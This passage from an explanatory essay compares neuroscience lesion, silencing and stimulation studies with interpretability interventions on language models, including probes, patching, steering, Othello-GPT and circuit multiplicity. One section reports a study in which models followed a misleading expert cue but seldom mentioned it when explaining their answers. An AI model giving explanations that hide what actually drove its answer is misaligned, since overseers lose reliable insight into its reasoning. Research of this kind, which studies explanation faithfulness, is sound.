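| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Fall in sensitivity to motion after silencing | 68.5% | 3.7% |
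| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |

If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a neuron's average response differs between the two choices by 0.14 standard deviations when its choice probability is 0.54, and by 0.74 when it is 0.70. Silencing LIP had no statistically significant effect on the monkeys' sensitivity or on their preference for one side, although these correlations suggest that LIP should have mattered more than MT. The 3.7% figure is uncertain by roughly five or six percentage points either way, so silencing LIP could have caused a small loss, but not one as large as silencing MT did.

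Silencing LIP did affect performance in a control task, where the monkeys could look at the remembered location of either of two targets for a reward. The share of choices that went to the target on the affected side fell by about nine percentage points, and eye movements to that side became less accurate. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear to be critical for judgements in the main task and may result from feedback or long training. They also allowed that other areas might do the same work in parallel.

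Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) tested this last possibility in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They mapped the neurons of interest in four monkeys, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume of cortex that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first.

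In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by 500, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker on later days. Researchers who averaged over many trials and sessions could therefore miss the bias.

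Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections left too many relevant neurons active, which could have allowed faster compensation. They also suspect that the earlier motion display gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence. The brain may compensate rapidly for reduced MT activity as well. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) suppressed MT neurons with light and found that this biased the monkeys' judgements only temporarily (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*).

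If disrupting a signal doesn't impair behaviour, that does not prove the brain had no use for the signal. Jeurissen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP slightly biased monkeys' decisions and changed how long they took to decide, by amounts consistent with a change in accumulated evidence. Katz and colleagues object that current in LIP can activate connected areas, so those effects have other possible explanations.

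The compensation study supports a causal role for LIP better than it supports any particular account of what LIP represents. Silencing LIP could bias monkeys against one side by disrupting a running total of the evidence, or by making them generally neglect targets on that side. Katz and colleagues saw such neglect when the monkeys had no evidence to weigh. The effects on sensitivity might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they were inconsistent between animals.

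*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex that helps to direct eye movements, made monkeys take longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak. This pattern would be expected if they needed more evidence before committing to an answer. It is better evidence of what the silenced activity does than a shift towards one side is.

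### Making animals act as if they were elsewhere

Researchers call the hippocampal location cells described earlier "place cells". Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated an animal's place cells for either its starting position or a location where it had previously received a reward. The animal then behaved in a way that suited that location, although it was somewhere else.

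This is unusually direct evidence that the cells function as a representation of location, because the behaviour matched the place that the cells normally signal even though the surroundings did not change. That behaviour would be harder to explain if the cells only recorded where the animal was after other brain areas had worked it out.

In a second experiment, researchers stimulated a reward pathway in a sleeping animal's brain each time a chosen place cell fired, without manipulating the cell itself. After waking, the animal headed for the place where that cell normally fired. Its brain had apparently linked the reward to that place, even though the animal was not there when the reward came. The cell's firing may have indicated a wider pattern of activity across the hippocampus, so the experiment doesn't show that this cell alone represented the location.

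Similar methods support the claim that animals and people use the parietal signals for number described earlier. According to Pohl and colleagues, magnetic stimulation of parietal areas impaired people's processing of number, and a drug that silenced number-sensitive neurons stopped monkeys' behavioural responses to number. It is clearer from these results that the signal is used than whether it is for number alone or for a mixture of number and size.

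### How to intervene on a network

Experiments on artificial networks avoid many of these difficulties. A researcher can give a network the same input twice, change only the chosen activations the second time, and compare the outputs. The weights stay fixed, so the network can't learn to compensate over hundreds of trials.

Ablation, patching and steering follow the same basic procedure. The researcher runs the network up to a chosen layer, changes some activations there, runs the remaining layers as usual, and records the output. The methods differ in how the activations are changed.

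In an ablation, the researcher sets activations to zero, replaces them with their average over many inputs, or removes only the part that lies along one direction. Suppose a token has activations h = (5, 5) and a probe for truth points along u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activations score (5 × 0.6) + (5 × 0.8) = 7 on the probe. Subtracting 7u leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. If the later layers depended on this direction, the network's answers should change.

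Patching replaces activations with those from another input. It takes three runs:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as "The capital of France is", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a target input, such as "The capital of Italy is", and record the answer.
3. Run it on the target again, but at a chosen layer and position, replace the activations with the stored ones.

If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activations contain something that affects which capital the network names. Repeating the third run at every layer and position shows where in the network the effect occurs.

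Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, v, to the activations:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. With h = (5, 5), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, the new activations are (6.2, 6.6), and the truth score rises from 7 to 9. The confidence experiment described earlier used this method to make a model abstain more or less often.

Ablation is the closest equivalent of a lesion, and steering resembles stimulating MT. Patching has no good equivalent in brains, because neuroscientists can't copy the activity of millions of neurons from one moment to another. The main advantage of patching over steering is that the copied activations occurred in the network, though perhaps never in combination with the rest of the target run.

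Redundancy causes the same problem as in LIP. If two parts of a network carry the same information and either is enough, ablating only one will change nothing. Researchers can ablate both, but first they have to find the second one.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known early demonstration of this kind is *Emergent World Representations* (2023), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello. In this game, players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip discs they have trapped. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules.

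A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty from the activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone was weak evidence, since the list of moves already determines the board. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and kept the list of moves the same. The network's predictions switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, its leading predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the intervention, compared with 2.68 without it.

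The method also worked for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. Memorised games can't explain this, because no game the network was trained on could have reached such a board.

The central finding has held up, but the original conclusion that the network encodes the board non-linearly has not. Linear probes had got more than 20% of the squares wrong, which suggested a non-linear encoding. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler explanation. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes using these labels were almost perfect, and simply adding vectors to the activations changed the predicted moves about as well as the original method had.

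*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online analysis from 2024, argued that the network works out the board with many narrow rules about particular squares and moves instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. This claim is about how the network computes the board state, and it is compatible with later layers using that state to choose moves. The Othello experiment shows that a network trained to predict sequences can form and use a representation of what the sequences describe. However, the network was small and only ever saw Othello, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots do the same for any given topic.

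### When decoding and use come apart

In the Othello network, the information that probes could read also affected the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the output, in one small experiment. They studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square tiles and processes each tile as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the tiles, and the network computes its answer from that token.

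Huang and Chang trained the network to count black squares and rectangles. After training, it counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image. They then compared pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and one with only A, and copied activations between the network's runs on the two images at each of the 12 layers. They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token.

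| Token and depth | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most surprising. When the researchers copied object A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run at a middle layer, the answer changed from 1 to 2. The reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Both images contain A, so copying a token that carried information only about A shouldn't have changed the answer. By the middle layers, A's token must therefore carry some information about the rest of the image.

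That information seems imprecise. Copying the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into a run that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Huang and Chang reported the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images. The token might also encode the count in a non-linear form.

The second row is less surprising given that the network reads its answer from CLS. An object token can affect the answer only if a later attention step passes its content on. After the last such step, nothing in an object token can affect the answer, however accurately a probe reads it. If a probe performs best in the last layer, researchers may therefore be looking at information that the network no longer uses.

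The middle-layer CLS result is different, because CLS does lead to the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information from the object tokens into CLS at that stage, so the later layers may override the copied count. As with silencing LIP, a system can correct for a change made to a signal at one point even if it normally uses that signal to reach an answer.

### Which parts of a direction carry its effect

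Even when an entire direction affects a model's answers, the parts that a probe makes most prominent may not be responsible for the effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They told the model to give false answers about factual statements and measured how often each intervention switched its answer between "True" and "False".

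To divide the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and the matching f is its strength for the current input. For any one input, most of the strengths are 0. Researchers usually call the directions "features", but "components" is clearer here, because a component need not correspond to any feature of interest. The autoencoder in this study had 16,384 components.

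A component's contribution to a probe's score is its alignment with the probe's direction multiplied by its strength, or how active it is. Choosing components by alignment alone is simple, but it can miss the ones that contribute most. For example, a component with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 10 adds 2.

Tiwari and colleagues compared this choice with several others. One ranking used gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change in each component would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". A "shared" set contained components that ranked highly on both alignment and gradient. Another set took account of strength as well as alignment. The researchers ablated 16 components at a time:

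| What they removed | Answers that switched | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Components chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared components | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Components closest to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Components with the highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random components | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the whole probe direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the direction had a causal effect. The 16 components closest to it accounted for only about a third of that effect. Removing them changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared components did, but switched half as many answers. It also removed more of the activations overall, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why fewer answers switched.

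This is evidence against judging components by their alignment alone. The probe may still be useful for finding them, since the set that combined alignment with strength had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction. The study mainly covers one model, layer, autoencoder and task, so results may differ in other cases.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared components changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model was therefore using these components, and they usually pushed it towards answering "True". The test doesn't show whether the components signal that a statement is true or just reflect a preference for the word "True", since either could have this effect.

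## Making an intervention say something about this feature

Raising the brain response that supposedly represents ripeness may make a participant eat more unripe apples even if the response has nothing to do with ripeness. This could happen in at least four ways:

- The change does general damage, so the participant chooses almost at random.
- The edit is so large that later processing reacts to the size of the disturbance, whatever the response normally carries.
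- The edit also changes other features. If a probe for ripeness points along (1, 0) and a probe for colour along (0.6, 0.8), adding (2, 0) to the activations raises the ripeness score by 2 and the colour score by 1.2.
- The edit creates a state that the system would never reach by itself. If a response is always either high or low, setting it to its average produces a level that no apple does.

The first two are the easiest to check. In a study of a truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues interpreted an effect only if the model still answered "True" or "False", and it always did. A damaged model might still give one of those answers, but it would probably switch in both directions, and nearly all the switches in this study were from "True" to "False". Removing the components that ranked highly on both alignment and gradient took away only 5.7% of the activations' overall size, so an oversized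 edit is unlikely to explain the effect.

### When silencing spreads beyond its target

A local disturbance in the brain can spread. Neuroscientists often silence parts of a mouse's cortex with light, using animals whose neurons contain light-sensitive proteins. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that blue light fell to half its strength 135 micrometres to the side of the beam's centre, but the silencing extended about a millimetre. Cortical neurons excite one another strongly, so when some stop firing, their neighbours lose input and go quiet too. After the light went off, neurons typically fired more than usual, which could also affect behaviour.

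The disturbance can also reach other brain areas. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced an area called Nif in songbirds, which severely degraded their courtship songs. Yet birds with permanent damage to Nif recovered their songs. The songs had degraded because the sudden loss of Nif disrupted HVC, a downstream area that helps control song, and HVC returned to normal within days. The temporary silencing alone would have suggested that the birds needed Nif to sing properly.

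### Complete and selective edits

An ideal edit is complete, leaving no trace of the feature's old value, and selective, leaving other features unchanged. These aims often conflict. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, silencing too little of a brain area can lead researchers to underestimate its role, while silencing tissue beyond its border can lead them to overestimate it.

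In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored edits to language models on both aims. They studied how BERT chooses a verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so the target feature was whether the subject is singular or plural. The edits were meant to leave the number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged. They used one set of probes to make the edits and another, fitted to separate data, to check them.

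Suppose that an edit should make a singular subject plural, and that the checking probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%. Completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that the probe for the other noun gave "plural" 80% before the edit and 60% after it. The largest possible change was 80 percentage points, so selectivity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different measure.) Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores:

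reliability = 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) = 0.82

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is low because it isn't complete.

These are the scores for three of the six methods they tested, in BERT's last layer:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces the value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
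| FGSM | Replaces the value, using a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the value, using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same fitted probes, so the difference between them comes from replacing the value instead of removing it. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has an inherent problem, because an English subject is either singular or plural and no sentence produces activations for a subject with no number. INLP's low completeness may therefore mean that the edit failed, or that the checking probes' readings are meaningless on such unnatural activations. In either case, the result of replacing a value is easier to interpret.

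AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most settings of AlterRep it almost always chose the wrong one. No method worked well in every layer, however, and the non-linear replacements were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B and reports high reliability for a new replacement method. But a selectivity score covers only the features someone thought to check, and in the BERT experiment there was only one.

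### A patch that opens a dormant route

Even patching can create unnatural states, because researchers often patch only one direction and leave the rest of the activations as they were.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, use a three-unit network to show what can go wrong. An input x sets the units to (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

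On an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and on an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch adds half that difference to each of the two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), so the output is (2 × 2) + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But neither patched unit normally carries the input to the output, and the patch changed the output only by using a difference in the first unit, which is disconnected, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

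Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 adds a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that attention in later layers uses this signal to pick the other name. Each layer also has a feed-forward step, which expands the 768 activations at each position to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768. In layer 8, this step had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

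The researchers used optimisation to find the direction that pushed the model most strongly towards the wrong name when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They measured how far each patch closed the gap between the logits of the two names. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Gap closed | Answers that switched |
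|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward step in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction within that step | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the compression discards | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the main activations after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward step closed almost half the gap, although patching the whole step closed none of it. Most of the effect also depended on a part of the direction that normally can't affect anything. There are many such parts because the compression discards at least three quarters of the dimensions. The last row shows that the same method can find a direction the model does seem to use.

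Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend the optimisation method, which some of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They interpret the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find anything, since the method often does far better. They also object that the logit measure can change a lot when behaviour doesn't. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the gap. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because a network can spread a signal over several components. Together, three effects of this size would reverse the answer.

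The reply also argues that subtracting the discarded part can make a good direction look bad. In the three-unit network, the third unit alone is obviously the right direction, but patching what remains of it after the subtraction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. The move is small because the subtraction shortens the direction. If the researcher rescales what remains to length 1, the patch moves the output all the way to 5. The misleading direction, after the same subtraction and rescaling, also moves it to 5. With or without rescaling, the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.

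The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and found switch rates of about 70% for the main activations and 4% for the feed-forward step. The groups disagree about whether the weaker effect is an "illusion" or a fact about how the network's representations are arranged. For a claim of functionality, the result for the whole step matters more than what the effect is called, because it suggests that the step does not normally pass on the names' positions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the step might instead contain two signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every such step.

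### Does an explanation use what caused the answer?

Another way to check an intervention is to subtract the effect of a matched null, an edit made by the same procedure but without the identity of the feature, from the effect of the real edit. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of null. It tests whether a language model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer.

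Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a cue, a sentence stating that an expert had concluded that a particular option was correct. That option was always wrong. The cue strongly affected the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned it:

| Model | Increase in choosing the named option | Explanations that mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
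| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

A model could use the cue while producing an explanation without mentioning it, so the text alone can't show whether the model used it. Eftekharizadeh therefore changed the activations and measured the effect on the probabilities for the first word of the explanation. The effect is scaled so that 1 equals the effect of rewriting the cue to name a different wrong option. The answer the model had to explain stayed the same throughout.

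An early experiment on Qwen3-1.7B copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The effect was 0.194, but it was still 0.189 when the copied activations came from a run whose cue named a different option, so almost all of it was unrelated to which option the cue named. This happened because the copied activations were misaligned with the text. After the alignment was corrected, the difference between the two kinds of copy was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022).

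#### The scrambled labels

In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction for each pair of options to the differences in activations between cues naming one option and cues naming the other. On new questions, these directions predicted the differences well, with an R² of 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B. One intervention removed the activations' component along the direction at the last token before the answer. A second replaced the component with its value under the other cue.

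Each real direction had two null directions for comparison. One was a random direction matched to how the activations vary overall. The other came from the same fitting procedure with the option labels scrambled.

In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the real direction had an effect of 0.0028, which was larger than the effect of removing a random direction in all three repetitions. Scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Subtracting their share leaves about 0.001, which was reliably above zero in two of the three repetitions. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that the scrambled directions' share be clearly below half, so the result failed. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a null might have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

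These effects are all tiny. Even the full 0.0028 is only 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the cue. The scrambled null may be too strict, because a scrambled direction is still a weighted mixture of differences between cues, and removing it probably removes some real information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh also notes that scrambling changes which pairs of options the fitting procedure compares.

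Of the other two models in the main comparison, Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component had a statistically detectable but negligible effect of about 0.0001.

#### How large each edit was

Edits along different directions can differ in size even when every direction has a length of 1. In the earlier ablation example, removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) changed the activations (5, 5) by 7, while removing the component along (0.8, −0.6) would change them by only 1. Researchers therefore need to measure the size of each edit.

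In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so their size doesn't explain why they reproduced so much of the effect. The random edits were about 1.9 times as large as the real ones, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

Edit size matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that passed, and it passed only the replacement test. The effect was 0.00047, and the scrambled directions reproduced 16 to 23% of it. But the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, size would explain part of the model's success, but not all of it.

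The answer being explained stays the same, so changing the option in the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with that answer. This pass might therefore show that the explanation is sensitive to the agreement rather than to which option the expert named.

#### Fixing the site in advance

Eftekharizadeh chose each model's layer by how well the fitted directions predicted differences in activations, before looking at any intervention's effect. Choosing the layer with the largest effect and then reporting that effect would exaggerate it, much as selecting voxels and testing them on the same scans does.

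Results from Llama-3.2-1B show why it helps to save some questions for a final test. Removing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, and the interval excluded zero. But on the final test questions the effect was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

The rule also has a drawback. It selected layer 2 or 3 in every model, probably because the activations there still closely reflect the words of the cue, but the models may use the cue in later layers when they generate the explanation.

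A failed test means "not established" rather than "absent", because the experiment edited only one direction, at one layer and one token. The cue also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still read it directly while producing the explanation, despite the edit.

### One task, thousands of defensible analyses

Even a carefully controlled result may depend on choices that another competent researcher would have made differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this dependence for analyses of GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. These analyses looked for the model's circuit, the subset of its connections that carries out the task. They require choices about how to rank the connections, how to disable them, how to measure success and how many to keep, among other things.

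Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis options, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mainly used and how many components it involved. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the task depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. Two analyses chosen at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Even with the most influential choice, the measure of success, held fixed, 59.4% of pairs led to different claims.

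Some of this disagreement reflects the size of the circuit. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the most common claim, and these circuits made up over a third of the total. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored the number of components in the claim, disagreement fell, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers matter most. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the analyses do find something real.

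The exact percentages also depend on which analyses were kept. One rule for choosing the circuit's size discarded almost none of the analyses that used one measure of success, but 63 to 78% of those that used the other three. The study covers only one model and one task, so disagreement could be higher or lower for other models or tasks.

Holding the sample of prompts fixed reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, so repeating an analysis on new prompts would not have revealed the problem. To test whether a conclusion is robust, researchers have to vary the method as well as the data.

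## What the four tests establish together, and whether more is needed

Most studies run only one or two of the four tests, so researchers often have to judge a claim from incomplete results. The table gives the strongest claim that each common pattern of results supports, if the tests were sound.

| Results | Strongest claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder can read the feature, and nobody has run the other tests | The state carries information about the feature in these conditions | The face area after the first comparison of faces with objects |
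| A decoder can read the feature, but not once a confound is fixed | The state carries information about the feature only through the confound | Response A, which follows an apple's colour |
| The state is conditionally specific but not invariant | The state carries a mixture of the feature and a rival | Response C, which ripeness and redness both raise |
| The state passes every test except use | The state carries a signal for the feature, which the system may or may not use | A copy of the ripeness response in a neighbouring patch of brain |
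| Altering the state changes behaviour, but a decoder can't read the feature | The system uses the state for something | Object tokens in the middle layers of the network that counted shapes |
| The state passes all four tests | The state represents the feature, for the tasks, stimuli and rival features tested | Place cells, for an animal's location |

The fourth row covers two situations. If nobody has altered the state, whether the system uses it is an open question. If someone has altered it and nothing else changed, that is evidence against use. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the signal the intervention removed and whether the system could compensate, as monkeys apparently did when researchers silenced LIP.

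In the third row, the researcher may have described the feature wrongly. For example, a response may be high only for ripe green apples and unripe red ones. Pohl and colleagues calculate that such a response scores 1 on sensitivity, specificity and invariance when the feature of interest is that combination of color and ripeness.

A researcher can explain away almost any failure by changing the description of what a response represents, so the new description needs its own test. Response C is high for 30% of unripe red apples and 90% of ripe red ones. If C adds ripeness to redness in fixed proportions, it should be high for about 60% of half-ripe red apples and 40% of half-ripe green ones. The researcher can check these predictions on apples that were not used to form the description.

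### Combining results from different studies

The tests have no fixed order. Pohl and colleagues ordered them for ease of explanation, and say that in practice researchers move back and forth between them, with one result suggesting the next test. Research on orientation began in 1959 with recordings of what V1 neurons responded to. Their account of research on number starts with functionality, the last test, and describes patients whose parietal damage impaired their grasp of number. The impairment suggested that the area was used for number, and scans and recordings from monkeys then showed that its activity varied with number.

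Few studies cover all four tests, partly because each needs a different experiment. Researchers discovered place cells in 1971, and by 1993 they could infer an animal's position from a population of them. An experiment in 2015 made animals act as if a place were rewarding, and one in 2020 made them act as if they were somewhere else.

A state that represents a feature can also fail a test by chance. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of detecting the property it is meant to detect. If the tests are independent, the state will pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). One failed test is therefore a poor reason to abandon a claim, unless the test was very likely to succeed if the claim were true.

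Tests passed in different studies can be combined only if they concern the same state, the same feature and the same conditions. For instance, in Huang and Chang's counting network, object tokens affected the answer at one depth, and a linear probe could read the count from them at another. A reviewer who recorded only "object tokens", without the depth, would wrongly credit the same state with both properties.

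Testing a whole brain region can mislead in the same way. Suppose that one group of neurons in a region carries information about ripeness that nothing uses, and another group makes the participant hungry. A decoder will find information about ripeness in the region, and stimulating the region will make the participant eat. Both results are correct, but neither group passes both tests.

The feature can also change between studies without anyone noticing. Neither a probe for whether a model's answer is correct nor an intervention that changes how readily the model abstains shows that the same state tracks correctness and guides abstention, though both seem to be about confidence. Results can depend on the conditions of the test too. The parietal signal for number was stronger when people attended to number, and some truth directions change when the prompt asks whether a statement is correct,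 so passing a test in one condition doesn't show that the system would pass it in the other.

Neuroscientists can't meet this standard exactly, because they can rarely run every test on the same neurons in the same animal. Instead, they pick out a type of neuron by a shared criterion, such as firing at one location, and assume that neurons of that type behave alike. Researchers who study an open language model don't need that assumption, because they can run all four tests on the same activations.

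### Information plus an effect on behaviour

Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that two tests, whether a state carries information about a feature and whether it affects behaviour, are not enough to show that the state represents the feature. Researchers added the second test to answer the objection that a decoder may read information the brain doesn't use. Brooke-Wilson accepts that this made the evidence much stronger, but the two tests together can still produce both false positives and false negatives.

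In the example of a false positive, the visual system doesn't represent how heavy things are, but people can judge it from texture because rocky things tend to be heavier than papery ones. A decoder could then work out which objects are heavy from the brain's response to texture, and people would also judge mass well by relying on that response. The response would pass both tests for representing mass, although it represents texture rather than mass.

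Directly altering the state doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a participant eats an apple whenever response A is high. In the original sample of apples, the participant eats most of the ripe apples and few of the unripe ones. If a researcher raises A artificially, the participant eats more unripe apples. We would expect the same results if A were a ripeness signal, even though A follows only colour.

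Testing ripe and unripe apples of the same colour would expose the mistake, so Brooke-Wilson's argument refutes the two-test standard but not the four tests together. But it raises a problem for the conditional test when the feature is abstract. The brain can only see mass by inferring it from texture, shape, volume and other visible cues. If a researcher holds all of these fixed, no visible sign of a difference in mass remains, so even a real visual representation of mass would fail the test.

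The researcher can instead fix one cue at a time. A signal for mass should rise with volume when texture is fixed, and change with texture when volume is fixed. As in the studies that varied coherence and distance separately, the researcher also has to check that the cues combine correctly, so that doubling an object's volume raises the signal more if the object is made of stone than if it is made of paper.

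False negatives arise because other processes intervene between perception and decision. People may represent a feature but ignore it because of their strategy or where they direct their attention. Some states may never be available to decisions. For instance, the visual system may represent an object's size before correcting for distance, and people may have no access to that earlier value. False negatives are a problem for any standard that requires an effect on behaviour. They are less of a problem for Pohl and colleagues' version of functionality, which also counts effects on later neural processing.

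Brooke-Wilson's alternative comes from a theory by Adam King and Randy Gallistel, on which a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. The technical term is a functional homomorphism, a mapping f that preserves structure:

f(x) * f(y) = f(x * y)

Here x and y are things in the world, and f(x) and f(y) are the brain states that stand for them. The first * is an operation on brain states, and the second is the corresponding operation on things. For example, if someone adds three apples to two, the states for "three" and "two" should together produce the state for "five". Similarly, a heavy object dents a pillow more deeply than a light one, so the state for "heavy" should produce an expectation of a deeper dent.

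Brooke-Wilson therefore recommends looking for related quantities together. A study that decodes mass is more convincing if it also decodes the expected dent, the severity of a collision and other things that depend on mass. This makes some accidental matches less likely. But a decoder could succeed at all of these by using a response to texture, because rocky things make deeper dents and cause worse collisions. Altering the supposed mass signal would be more informative. If the expected dent changes and the perceived texture does not, texture is no longer a good explanation.

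Philosophers have proposed further conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, list five from leading theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states cause the system's behaviour.
- The system reasons with them in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they stand for.
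- The states came about through a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Sensitivity and functionality cover the first two. The third and fourth overlap with Brooke-Wilson's proposal, and experiments can test them. For the fourth, Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on how language models represent colours and directions. The fifth concerns the system's history, so no measurement of the present system can settle it. If an accident produced an exact copy of a trained network, the copy would get the same results on every test, but under a theory that requires selection, it would not represent anything. This difference would not matter to someone who wants to predict or change what the network does.

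### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers criteria designed for language models. Activations represent a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
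- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

Most of Harding's paper is about how to test these conditions with probes and related methods. The first two correspond to sensitivity and functionality, while the third has no counterpart among the four tests. Philosophers usually consider this third condition essential because it separates representations from natural signs. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire, but it doesn't misrepresent anything when there is no fire.

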